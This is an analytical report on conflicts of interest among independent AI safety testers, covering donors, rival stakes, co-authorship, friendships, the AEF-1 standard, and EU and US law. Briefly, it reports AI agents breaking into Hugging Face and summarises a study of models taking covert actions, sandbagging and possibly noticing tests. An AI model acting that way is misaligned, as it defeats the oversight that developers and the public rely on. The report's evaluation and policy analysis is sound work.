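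That ban would limit what could become a very large source of money. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's revised safety policy in February 2026, has written that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review it. Under the same policy, outside reviewers should have no financial interest in Anthropic. If that condition covers only shares and contracts, a reviewer could meet it while getting a third of its income from donations by Anthropic's staff.

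### Foundations whose wealth depends on AI

Bak-Coleman's main complaint is that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that set up the supposedly independent testers. He asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell.

Coefficient Giving is the largest charitable funder of AI safety work. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Smith reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Semafor, 2026) that Coefficient had given away about $7 billion and expected to give $2 billion that year. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and that safety organisations such as Redwood Research would not exist without philanthropy.

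In November 2025, Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient, a funder with a stake in Anthropic. Redwood was one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Coefficient had no financial reason to want a mild report on OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, and any influence the stake had on Redwood would have made the report harsher. The same grant would be a concern if Redwood assessed Anthropic, so a regulator has to judge donors' shares separately for each test.

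Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. This reply has some merit, because those donors can no longer spend the gains on themselves. But the charities can give away more when the shares rise, and testers may be among the recipients.

At Anthropic's February valuation of $380 billion, Transformer put the seven co-founders' pledges to give away 80% of their wealth at about $38 billion. At the June valuation, the same pledges would be worth about $97 billion. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that the budget for examining AI companies will therefore shrink when their share prices fall.

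This is a good argument about budgets but a weaker one about bias. If Anthropic lost half its value, the nonprofit in the table would lose $1.6 million a year. The nonprofit would have a reason to soften a report only if it thought the report might cause such a fall, and few reports could. Donors can deal with the budget problem by selling shares now and giving several years' money at once, which also makes it harder for them to punish a report they dislike.

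A ban on donations from anyone with a financial interest in AI would leave testers almost nobody to ask for money. METR thanks "individuals from Jane Street", a trading firm that Anthropic lists among the significant investors in its $30 billion funding round of February 2026. Those individuals may own none of the firm's stake, which may be a tiny part of its business. Most other large fortunes include shares in Google, Microsoft or Amazon, which build frontier models themselves. A regulator should therefore rely on disclosure for donors instead of a ban. A tester could name everyone who supplies more than, say, 5% of its income and ask each of them to declare any stake in a developer above a set amount. Smaller donors have too little influence to justify the paperwork.

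### When a rival owns part of the tester

A tester who owns shares in a rival developer has a reason to be harsh. For example, Anthropic may gain customers if a bad report delays an OpenAI model, so a tester working for OpenAI could profit from owning Anthropic shares. A testing organisation can have the same incentive if a rival developer owns part of it.

Goodfire, one of the four embedded assessors that OpenAI named on 16 November 2026, works on interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal calculations to explain how it behaves. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors in its 2025 funding round. Menlo Ventures, which led the round, adds in *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025) that this was Anthropic's first direct investment in another company, and that some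 of Goodfire's earliest money had come from a fund that Menlo leads jointly with Anthropic. A Menlo partner also joined Goodfire's board, and Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic.

Neither company has said publicly how big Anthropic's stake in Goodfire is or whether Anthropic still holds it. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announces a later $150 million funding round at a $1.25 billion valuation and does not name Anthropic among the investors.

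Anthropic owns part of Goodfire and not the reverse, so the stake does not make Goodfire richer when Anthropic does well. Any influence would have to come through votes, a friendly board member or the hope of more investment. Anthropic could gain far more from a report that hurts a rival than its stake is worth. If a damaging report on OpenAI raised Anthropic's value by only 0.5%, Anthropic would gain about $4.8 billion, nearly four times Goodfire's entire value in that later round. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has tried to influence Goodfire's work. But a regulator should ask what a rival can make the tester do, since a small stake with a board seat may matter more than a large one without votes.

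Goodfire also has a reason to please OpenAI. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes several conversations in the summer between Goodfire and OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable on other terms. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but OpenAI could make another offer. A price four times Goodfire's last valuation would reward all its shareholders, including any staff who own shares. A regulator could ban a developer from buying a tester, or negotiating to buy one, during a test and for a year afterwards. It could prove a breach from company records, and testing does not require a takeover.

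The two pressures on Goodfire push in opposite directions, but nobody can know whether they cancel out. Even a tester that cannot forge evidence can please a developer's rival by calling the developer's weak safeguards inadequate rather than imperfect. Bak-Coleman points to a rule American heart specialists use when writing treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. Under a similar rule, Goodfire could search OpenAI's models for faults, but testers without a rival's money would judge whether the models are safe.

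OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire already comes close to that. OpenAI says that its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's assessments and will use them to make models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Goodfire will also publish findings, and readers should know who owns the company when they weigh its opinions.

Developers will do some of the checking for stakes in rivals, because they do not want people with ties to a competitor working on their premises. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the staff it sends to work there, and OpenAI can screen them for conflicts of interest. OpenAI has good reason to reject someone who holds Anthropic shares but little reason to reject someone who holds OpenAI shares, so the testing organization or a regulator has to check for OpenAI shares.

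## Co-authorship, prestige and friendship

The remaining benefits on the list are joint papers, public credit and goodwill. They cost a developer very little and don't appear in its accounts. A tester can sell her shares and show a regulator the brokerage statement, but she has no similar way to give up a friendship or a wish to be well thought of.

Some of Tirole's evidence for hidden non-monetary transfers came from the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly. Managers there had great trouble learning from foremen what went on in the workshops, because most foremen sided with the workers. A foreman who defended his workers had a calmer workshop, and when something went wrong the workers blamed people higher up.

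Tirole also lists the affection and respect that grow between people who work together, and cites Scherer's observation that American defence contractors often took the blame for officials' mistakes. An AI developer could do a tester a similar favour. If a tester gets a meaningless result from a badly set up experiment, the developer's engineers may be the first to notice. If they tell the tester privately instead of announcing the mistake, a regulator would never learn of the favour.

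Co-authorship, prestige and friendship can all benefit a tester without a side contract. In the honesty condition, friendship works much like *h*, the loss on a tester's shares. Publishing a harsh report hurts people she likes, which makes her worse off even if nobody at the developer responds.

### Writing papers with the company under test

In September 2025 researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI published a joint paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, with Bronson Schoen of Apollo as first author. They trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about a written rule against covert action before acting. Covert actions included secretly breaking a rule and deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

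Apollo could not have done this alone, since only OpenAI can retrain o3 or show outsiders its full reasoning. OpenAI got help from specialists in catching models that scheme. Despite the co-authorship, the paper also reports results that OpenAI had no commercial reason to want. Some covert actions survived the training, and Schoen and colleagues could not rule out that the models had improved partly because they noticed the tests. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of new research, put this more strongly, saying that the gains partly reflected awareness of the tests.

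But Apollo also tests OpenAI's models before release. If OpenAI used the same training on a later model and asked Apollo to test that model for scheming, Apollo would be evaluating a remedy its own staff had helped develop. A finding that the remedy had failed would embarrass both OpenAI and Apollo's authors.

A regulator can see a joint paper and prove who wrote it from the author list. It can't easily prove that the paper was tied to a finding, because the developer controls much of the paper's value to the tester after seeing the test results. The developer has to consent to publication, supply the data and clear the text. If its legal review takes six months, another group may publish first, and outsiders can't tell whether the lawyers were slow or an executive delayed the paper out of annoyance at the results.

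Co-authorship is mostly separable from testing. Apollo Research could test a new OpenAI model without writing a paper with OpenAI, though it would know less about how to test it. Apollo has four published rules on conflicts of interest, and three of them concern money. The fourth forbids work that would misrepresent its research, which would rule out a false statement in a joint paper but wouldn't stop a tester from choosing a gentler question for the next evaluation.

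### Credit in the developer's own report

Developers release most new models with a system card, a long document on what the model can do and how they tested it. METR (2026) wrote a summary for the card of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft, and METR signed off on the final version. METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. METR also ran a few tests during ten business days of access.

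Such a passage lets the tester reach everyone who reads the card, and it lets the developer show that a respected outsider has looked at its model.

The regulator can read the credit in the card, but it can't see whom the developer left out. It would be better to require the credit than to ban it, even though the sorting rule would suggest a ban because testing doesn't depend on the credit. A ban would stop readers from learning who had tested the model. If developers had to list every outside tester in the same form and print whatever summary each one wrote, harsh testers would get the same credit as mild ones. METR also posts its summaries on its own website, so a reader could notice if a developer dropped one.

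The developer's control over the wording matters as much as the credit, and it has varied a good deal within a single year.

| METR's text | What the company could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Each of four companies could redact its own non-public information, but none could block the report | METR sent a draft a week early and made minor edits |
| Summary in the Mythos 5.1 system card, September 2026 | Anthropic could review and edit the text | METR signed off on the final version |
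| Review of part of Anthropic's August Risk Report, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto publication or redact anything | No redactions, minor changes |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the third text in the table, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed the veto and said that their conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review. They expected different terms in future. Readers know that Anthropic cut nothing, but not whether the three would have written more sharply without the veto.

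A tester may hold back even when it controls what it publishes. No company could block the *Frontier Risk Report*, but METR tried not to invite striking comparisons between the four companies on safety or capabilities. It mentions this alongside other concessions it made while trying to keep good working relationships. A regulator deciding which company to inspect first would have wanted those comparisons.

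Reviewing a developer's document can also turn into helping to write it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR commented on drafts of Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotage. Both organisations revised their texts several times. An earlier version of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The published version lists 12, of which three are significant and some are new.

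METR says that Anthropic dealt with some of them, which is the purpose of a review. For example, Anthropic published more detail on how its models differed from one another at METR's suggestion. But a reader can't tell which issues Anthropic fixed and which METR withdrew, or why. METR deserves credit for giving the count, which it did in a footnote. A regulator could also ask for the first list, with a line on what happened to each issue, and the tester would need perhaps a day to prepare it.

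### Friends and shared offices

METR disclosed, in a statement that Gyges quotes, that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It added that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some staff of AI companies. A METR team now works in Anthropic's offices. The two organisations already had a well-established relationship, since METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times over the previous year.

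Gyges welcomes METR's candour but thinks the disclosure understates the problem. Gyges argues that an accountant would generally have a conflict of interest after living with or dating someone at the company under audit, and that the accountant's managers would too if they had a similar history with the company's managers. By that standard, METR would probably have to recuse itself from all work on Anthropic.

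The comparison is stricter than the written American rules, which name spouses, live-in partners and close relatives. Former partners and housemates fall under a general test of whether a reasonable investor would doubt the auditor's objectivity. A regulator that applied this test to METR might still agree with Gyges. But METR's sentence refers only to "some staff", so the regulator couldn't tell from it whether the people with close friends at Anthropic worked on Anthropic, which is what matters.

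Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. This is a good idea and more practical than public disclosure. Few people want to list their former partners on a website, but more might name them to a reviewer in confidence. The reviewer could then report how many members of each team had close ties to the developer and whether any of them led the work.

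A regulator couldn't go much further than that, because it can prove that two people shared an office or a flat but not how much they like each other. Excluding everyone with such ties would also remove many of the people who know how to do the tests. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges. If 15 of them had a close friend at Anthropic, 20 would be left to fill a team of six, and some work at other companies would also need staff.

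### Auditors and analysts who shared a university

Researchers can measure whether such ties change reports in auditing. Chinese audit reports carry the names of the individual accountants who sign them, so Yuyan Guan, Lixin Su, Donghui Wu and Zhifeng Yang (2016) could check whether the accountants had attended the same universities as their clients' executives. Those who had were more likely to give a favourable opinion, especially when the client was in financial trouble.

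The connected clients used more discretion in adjusting their reported profits and were more likely to correct them downwards later. Investors reacted less to their earnings, and the connected auditors charged higher fees. These findings count against the innocent explanation that a shared background helps an auditor to understand the company and see that it is sounder than it looks.

The effect could be larger in AI testing, because some testers have worked or lived with the people they assess, while two people who went to the same university may never have met. But auditors in China face fewer lawsuits than those in America, where fear of being sued seems to have kept auditors strict with large clients. The study is good evidence that weak social ties can soften reports, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

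Ties can also bring in information. Lauren Cohen, Andrea Frazzini and Christopher Malloy (2010) did a similar study of American share analysts. Before Regulation Fair Disclosure, analysts' recommendations on companies where they had a university tie to senior managers earned about 9.4% a year more than their other recommendations. The advantage almost vanished once the regulation stopped managers from briefing favoured analysts, but it lasted in Britain, where the law on selective disclosure did not change.

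A tester who gets only a few weeks with a finished model may learn a lot from a friend at the developer, such as which internal test gave a worrying result. Embedded testers can learn such things officially. This removes much of the benefit of having friends at the developer, but it doesn't make testers less reluctant to hurt those friends.

A shared outlook is even harder to detect. Many testers and developers' safety staff read the same research and worry about the same dangers. They may all neglect a danger that none of them finds interesting, and the test logs would still look complete.

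### Keeping the authors away from the verdict

If organisations that test a developer had been forbidden to write papers with it, the public would have lost either the scheming study or Apollo's evaluations of OpenAI. A narrower rule could apply to individuals. Anyone who has written a paper with a developer's staff in the past two years, or is drafting one, could explain methods to the evaluation team but not choose its tests or sign its report. To enforce this, the regulator would need only the list of authors and the list of evaluators.

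In a small organisation, the rule has to cover its leaders. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's co-founder and chief executive, co-wrote Apollo's paper with OpenAI. Someone else would have to approve Apollo's reports on OpenAI, ideally a board member whose pay and reputation do not depend on the joint research.

The developer and tester need to agree on publication rights before anyone knows the results. Their contract could give the developer 30 days to point out trade secrets and security risks, after which the tester may publish. The same clause should cover joint papers, so that the developer can't approve a favorable paper in a week and delay a critical one for a year.

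Medical journals have tried something similar. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors reserves authorship for people who contributed substantially to a study, helped to write or revise the article, approved the final version and accept responsibility for all of it. In 2001 its members also said they would not publish studies whose sponsor alone controlled the data or could withhold publication.

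The rules on authorship seem to have helped a little. Joseph Wislar and colleagues surveyed authors in six leading journals and found that 21% of articles had an undeserving or missing author in 2008, down from 29% in 1996. The rule on sponsors has done less. Benjamin Kasenda and colleagues read the plans for 647 clinical trials. Of the 456 plans that mentioned an agreement on publication, 393 allowed the company to review the article or object to it. In 25 published articles, the authors implied that they had been free to publish, but the trial plans for 18 of these contained a restriction. Journals had mostly relied on the authors' statements, so a regulator of AI testing should ask for the contract.

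These measures won't end friendships between testers and the developer's staff, so the remaining remedy is to add people with no friends at the developer. Two outsiders could join each evaluation, with full access to its logs and the right to publish a dissent. They need not be the best testers in the field, and might come from aviation safety or hospital inspection. Their job would be to ask why the team had dropped a test or softened a sentence, which is awkward to ask a colleague whose friends built the model.

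## What today's conflict-of-interest rules catch and miss

No rule in force in December 2026 requires a test team to include outsiders like these. Most rules are voluntary. Testers have written a standard and an open letter, testers and developers have published their own policies, and a few laws mention outside testing but specify little about who may do it.

### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations, in December 2025. The forum now has twelve member organisations, and Transluce founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, SecureBio and the research institute RAND among the other founding members, and reports that the European AI Office endorsed key provisions of the standard. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*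 (2026) lists staff of Transluce, METR and SecureBio among the standard's authors, so testers wrote the rules they now apply to themselves. American accountants also wrote their own auditing rules until Congress set up a public board to do so in 2002.

Much of the standard concerns the test rather than the tester's ties. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises these parts. The tester must at least be able to send the model open-ended requests, and ideally see its internal workings. The tester also needs time and enough computing power to explore and repeat its tests, and must control the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results.

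In the clauses Bak-Coleman quotes, the standard bars the developer from having "organizational or financial control over the evaluator" (section 2.2) and requires the tester to clearly disclose potential conflicts (section 2.4). A checklist for these disclosures covers, among other things, whether anyone on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. A tester with most other kinds of conflict can therefore meet the standard by disclosing them.

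METR filled in the checklist for its *Frontier Risk Report* and its November assessment of Anthropic, and Transluce used AEF-1 for its study of conversations about mental health. SecureBio applies the standard to every model assessment and has published how it does so. It takes money from some companies to cover its costs and none from others, discloses which, and refuses any funding that depends on results. Developers see its reports before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they may not redact a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio also keeps some test tasks to itself and withholds the solutions to others from developers. Epoch AI's original contract with OpenAI for FrontierMath did not protect most of the problems in either way.

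### The open letter and Anthropic's criteria

The forum's letter on embedded evaluation is stricter than AEF-1. It appeared on 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, and now has more than 200 signers, according to Transluce. The signers reject rewards that depend on findings, and they also want embedded testers to have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers. Accenture would probably fail this requirement because it is the largest corporate user of Claude Code. A regulator could prove such business from contracts and invoices, and a tester does not need it to run a test. But the rule would have to set a minimum amount, because almost any large firm buys something from an AI developer or sells something to one.

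The AI Evaluator Forum also wants developers to shield embedded testers from retaliation for unflattering conclusions. The letter mentions protection from lawsuits, and funding that testers can count on even after such a conclusion. A lawsuit is easy to see, but a developer can also retaliate by not inviting a tester back, which the letter does not name as retaliation. If it did, the tester would still have to show why the developer hadn't invited them. The funding condition is stronger because nobody has to prove a motive. A tester that has already received three years' funding keeps it whatever the developer thinks of the report, though the tester may still lose access.

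The letter would confine redactions to a time-limited process that protects intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security and public safety. For METR's November assessment, Anthropic could cut any non-public information. The letter's limits might not have kept in the evidence that Anthropic removed, since a company can claim that most information useful to its rivals is intellectual property. The signers also want testers to have prompt and unfiltered contact with the developer's board, which might have helped more because a tester could at least tell the directors what management had cut.

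Anthropic published its own criteria four weeks after the letter. Under them, a tester should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture probably meets the financial criterion, since Anthropic's fees can only be a small part of so large a firm's revenue, but it would fail the letter's condition on other business. METR meets the financial criterion because it takes no fee.

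Operational dependence is harder to judge. A strict reading would disqualify every embedded tester, including the ones Anthropic has chosen, because they work with the company's own equipment and internal tools. A narrower reading would exclude only testers that could not continue their other work without the developer. Under either reading, Anthropic decides whether its own testers qualify.

### METR's policy

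METR reduces its conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in the relevant report. Its reasonable-outsider test covers far more than AEF-1's checklist. It can include an old friendship, a job that ended last year or an unspoken hope of employment without a separate question for each.

The test works less well for a conflict that affects every assessment. METR needs developers' cooperation and has acknowledged that this affected its pilot, so a reasonable outsider might trust all its assessments somewhat less. If METR treated that loss of trust as material and could not remove the cause, it would have to attach the same warning to every report, and readers would soon skip it. If METR did not treat it as material, the policy would not address what may be METR's most important conflict.

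METR's outright bans on money from AI companies and on gifts from frontier developers' employees are easier to check, since an accountant could confirm compliance with both from METR's bank records in an afternoon.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

On 28 November 2026 Bak-Coleman criticised the forum's members for their ties to AI money. People involved in the project then contacted him and pointed him to the AEF-1 standard. He answered on 3 December with a list of its loopholes. The forum does not seem to have replied publicly in the two days since.

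Some of what he says about AEF-1 itself is unfair. He contrasts its 19 pages with the single page on conflicts of interest from the medical journal editors' committee, but AEF-1 also has to cover access, methods and redaction. He has a better point about its 39 references. Nearly all of them concern AI, although other fields had already worked out answers to several of the problems he raises.

The question about employment misses past jobs, past consulting and pending offers. It asks whether a person "simultaneously" works for a developer, so someone who left last month can answer no. But section 2.4 also contains a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, and a pending job offer is clearly relevant.

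METR's two reports show how well that duty works. In November, METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment but still disclosed in the same report that a team member had discussed a job with Anthropic. In May, the checklist for the *Frontier Risk Report* omitted that a contributor had recently worked at OpenAI, one of the companies assessed. Asking about ties since a specific date would have caught both cases, whatever the testers thought relevant.

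Bak-Coleman notes that section 2.2 names only the developer under test. A competitor could therefore control the tester without breaking that section, and the tester would only have to disclose the competitor's shares. He gives Goodfire's work at OpenAI as an example, since Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, but concedes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control. The gap exists whether or not Goodfire is an example of it, and adding the words "or its competitors" would close it.

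His remaining objections concern relatives, donors and future access. The table compares all of them with AEF-1 as he quotes it.

| Conflict | AEF-1 now | Wording that would help | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past job or consulting | General duty to disclose | Ask about the last four years | Loyalty to old colleagues |
| Job talks during the test | General duty to disclose | Ask about any contact over a job | A hope that the tester has told nobody about |
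| Relatives' shares | Specific only for spouses, partners and dependants | Add parents, siblings and adult children | Shares the tester doesn't know about, which cannot affect the report |
| Control by a rival | Disclosure of the rival's shares | Ban it, as for the developer | Influence that falls short of control |
| Donors' stakes in AI | No specific question | Ask every donor above 5% of income | Smaller donors |
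| Future access | No specific question | Publish who can end the access, and how | Nearly all of the pressure |

His list of loopholes omits ties between testers, although his first article supplies evidence of them. The same people sit on the boards of several members of the forum, and a METR board member was once a founding adviser to Transluce. AEF-1's questions about employment and ownership cover ties between a tester and a developer, so they would miss these. A second tester discourages concealment only if it reaches its findings independently of the first, so a regulator that relies on two reports should ask for a list of the people, donors and premises that the two organisations share.

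### What disclosure can do for a reader

Every row of the table except the one on rivals relies on disclosure, which helps readers less than it may seem to. Suppose one model in five has a dangerous ability, and a strict tester would find and report it half the time. A clean report from a strict tester lowers the chance that the model has the ability from 20% to 11%. A lenient tester always gives a clean report, so the chance stays at 20%.

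A reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that the tester is lenient would put the chance of danger at about 12% after a clean report. If a disclosed conflict raises that 10% to 30%, the chance of danger rises to 14%. That two-point increase would change few decisions. Requiring disclosure matters more when readers can compare the tester with one that has no such conflict, or when the tester gives up the conflict to avoid disclosing it.

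Almost every tester of frontier models depends on developers for future access. If all of them disclose this, readers cannot use the disclosure to choose between them, and a tester can avoid having to make it only by leaving the field.

Adan and colleagues argue that a standard for judging one evaluation at a time will miss this. By their definition, independent testers can choose what to test, publish freely, continue through later model releases and look for embarrassing faults without putting their access at risk. They studied twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Groups that designed their own tests but relied on others for computing, data or models were partially independent at most. That finding follows partly from the definition, which already counts such reliance against a tester, so it is weak evidence that reliance changes what testers write.

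Their method of classifying resources is more useful to a regulator. They treat a charitable grant as under the tester's control, because the funder cannot take it back during the funded period, and a provider's credits as only partly under the tester's control. AEF-1 could adopt the same distinction by asking whether the developer can end the tester's access at its own discretion, and with how much notice. Testers could prove their answers with their contracts. Most would have to answer yes today, but a developer that granted access for a fixed term could then get credit for it.

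### What European law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks (large-scale risks to the public). The Code of Practice explains how. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outside evaluators test a model, in addition to their own staff, and not to store or analyse the evaluators' inputs without permission. The evaluators need expertise in the subject, adequate security and a confidentiality agreement.

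Two exceptions weaken this rule. A developer can skip outside evaluators if the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe enough. It can also skip them if it searches early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds no one both qualified and independent. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

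The second exception makes a strict definition of independence risky. If the European AI Office excluded every tester who hopes to be invited back, few would qualify. A developer might then truthfully report that it had found no qualified tester and release its model without an outside test.

The AI Office is now working out what independence means. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop where the office proposed scoring evaluators on qualifications and independence. Independence would mean freedom from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". The office selected participants from 19 organisations, partly for their experience of testing such models, so some were commenting on a scale that it may later apply to them.

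METR earns part of its income from a contract to advise the AI Office. The contract gives METR no reason to be lenient with developers, but the office may find it awkward to give its own adviser a low score.

If the office adds the two scores together, an evaluator's great skill could make up for heavy dependence on the developer. Setting a minimum for each score would avoid that. The office should score the terms of each engagement as well as the organisation. METR, for example, could have the same skill and funding in two engagements but face a developer's veto over its report in only one.

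### What American law leaves out

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of outside parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing it. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that clause. The law sets no standard for evaluators' independence. A developer must disclose that it used a tester, but not that it paid the tester, had hired its former staff or could veto its report.

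SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only the developer's employees who work on safety risks. An embedded tester may use the same tools and see the same incident, but would have no protection under that part of the law. Extending it to embedded testers would support the forum's demand about retaliation and add little extra work, since the developer already has to run a channel for its own employees' reports.

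New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, follows a similar model. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The act also requires no outside audit, so it has no rules about auditors' independence.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans that would go further than today's rules. Two weeks later, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) described safety claims as still resting entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. This slightly overstates the case, since government institutes also test some models, but developers give those institutes access voluntarily.

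According to Anthropic's summary of the White House accord, companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. An auditor normally checks a company against a written standard, while an evaluator may only run some tests on a model, so companies could keep this pledge in very different ways. Companies also choose which auditor or evaluator they partner with.

Laws elsewhere are no stricter on the whole. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 136 provisions, of which 90 involve self-assessment and 30 allow for an independent third party. Some fall into both groups because they let the developer choose. Most of the provisions for independent assessment come from older rules on banking and data protection. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, requires financial firms to have qualified outsiders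 review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. These reviews may protect a bank's customers, but the reviewer has no reason to check whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

### What financial auditors have to do

American rules for financial auditors start from the reasonable-investor test, much like METR's, and the Securities and Exchange Commission adds flat bans. Auditors may not hold shares in a client, take contingent fees from it or keep its books, and people who move from a client to its auditor may not help audit any period when they worked for the client. That last rule would suit AI testing well. A former OpenAI researcher at METR could assess OpenAI's new models but not the ones she had worked on, and METR would lose much less of her time than under a ban on all OpenAI work.

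Nobody checks what AI testers say about their independence, either. A public board inspects American audit firms, the largest of them every year, and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. Its inspectors can ask to see the employment records behind a claim of independence. Testers that adopt AEF-1 fill in its checklist about themselves, and one that answered falsely would risk its reputation but not a licence.

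A listed company's officers also have a legal duty not to coerce or mislead its auditor, but AEF-1's conflict-of-interest clauses leave nearly all the reporting to the tester. AI developers could be given similar duties, since they know which testers they have approached about jobs and which they have turned away.

When a listed American company changes its auditor, it must announce the change within four business days. It must disclose whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, and any serious disagreement over accounts in the previous two years. It must also ask the old auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with the disclosure, and file that letter publicly. A company can still dismiss a strict auditor, but investors find out and hear from both sides.

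A similar notice would suit embedded testers, because a regulator can date the start and end of their work. If the rule also covered cuts to the scope of the work, Anthropic would have had to give notice when it withdrew a planned check during METR's stay, and readers would not have had to rely on METR to mention it. Pre-release testing is harder to cover, because those testers always leave after a few weeks. For them, the developer could give notice whenever it released a new model without using a tester that had examined the previous one, and that tester could file a letter in reply.

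## Taking the choice of tester, fee and access away from the developer

A public notice would reveal that a developer had dropped a strict tester, but it wouldn't prevent the developer from doing so. A structural remedy gives that decision to someone else. Today the developer decides who does the testing, who pays for it, who gets access to the model and the company, and what the public may read afterwards.

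Under the honesty condition, a tester gains by hiding a finding when the developer's offer plus the tester's own loss from bad news (*kD* + *h*) exceeds the reward for reporting plus the expected penalty for hiding (*s* + *f*). The table shows what happens when an outside body takes over each decision.

| Decision | Effect on the honesty condition | What the developer can still use |
|---|---|---|
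| Who tests | It can no longer promise the next contract, so one channel closes | Jobs, free tokens, joint papers, access |
| Who pays | It can no longer reward a report through the fee, and the new payer can set *s* and raise *f* | The same, plus secret payments |
| Who gets access | The cheapest channel closes | Jobs, and the help its staff give during a test |
| What the public reads | It can no longer remove a finding by itself, so it needs the tester's help | Every channel that is still open |

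None of these changes affects *h*, so a tester who owns shares in the developer or has a close friend there is as reluctant as before to publish bad news.

In the earlier invented example with five channels, a developer with a large stake could offer a tester benefits worth 21. Removing the developer's control over fees and access cuts the offer to 13, including a job worth 10. Banning jobs as well cuts it to 3. Structural remedies therefore work best alongside bans.

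Publication needs attention even if every tester is honest, because a developer with a broad right to redact can hide a finding without offering anyone a benefit. A regulator that changed only the first three decisions would get better reports, but the public might never see them.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on the choice of tester and fee comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment there with the state's pollution board (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996 a court scheme had required certain highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in waste water and chimney gases, and sent the results to the board.

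An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, a team could take on at most 15 plants, and the board could strike off an auditor for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and the work cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Many auditors therefore cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. A fee well below the cost of an AI test would be a similar warning sign.

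Duflo and colleagues studied all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that fell under the scheme. They put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor by lot, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the measurements and left a modest profit.
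- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These colleges could not compete with the auditors for the plants in the study.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

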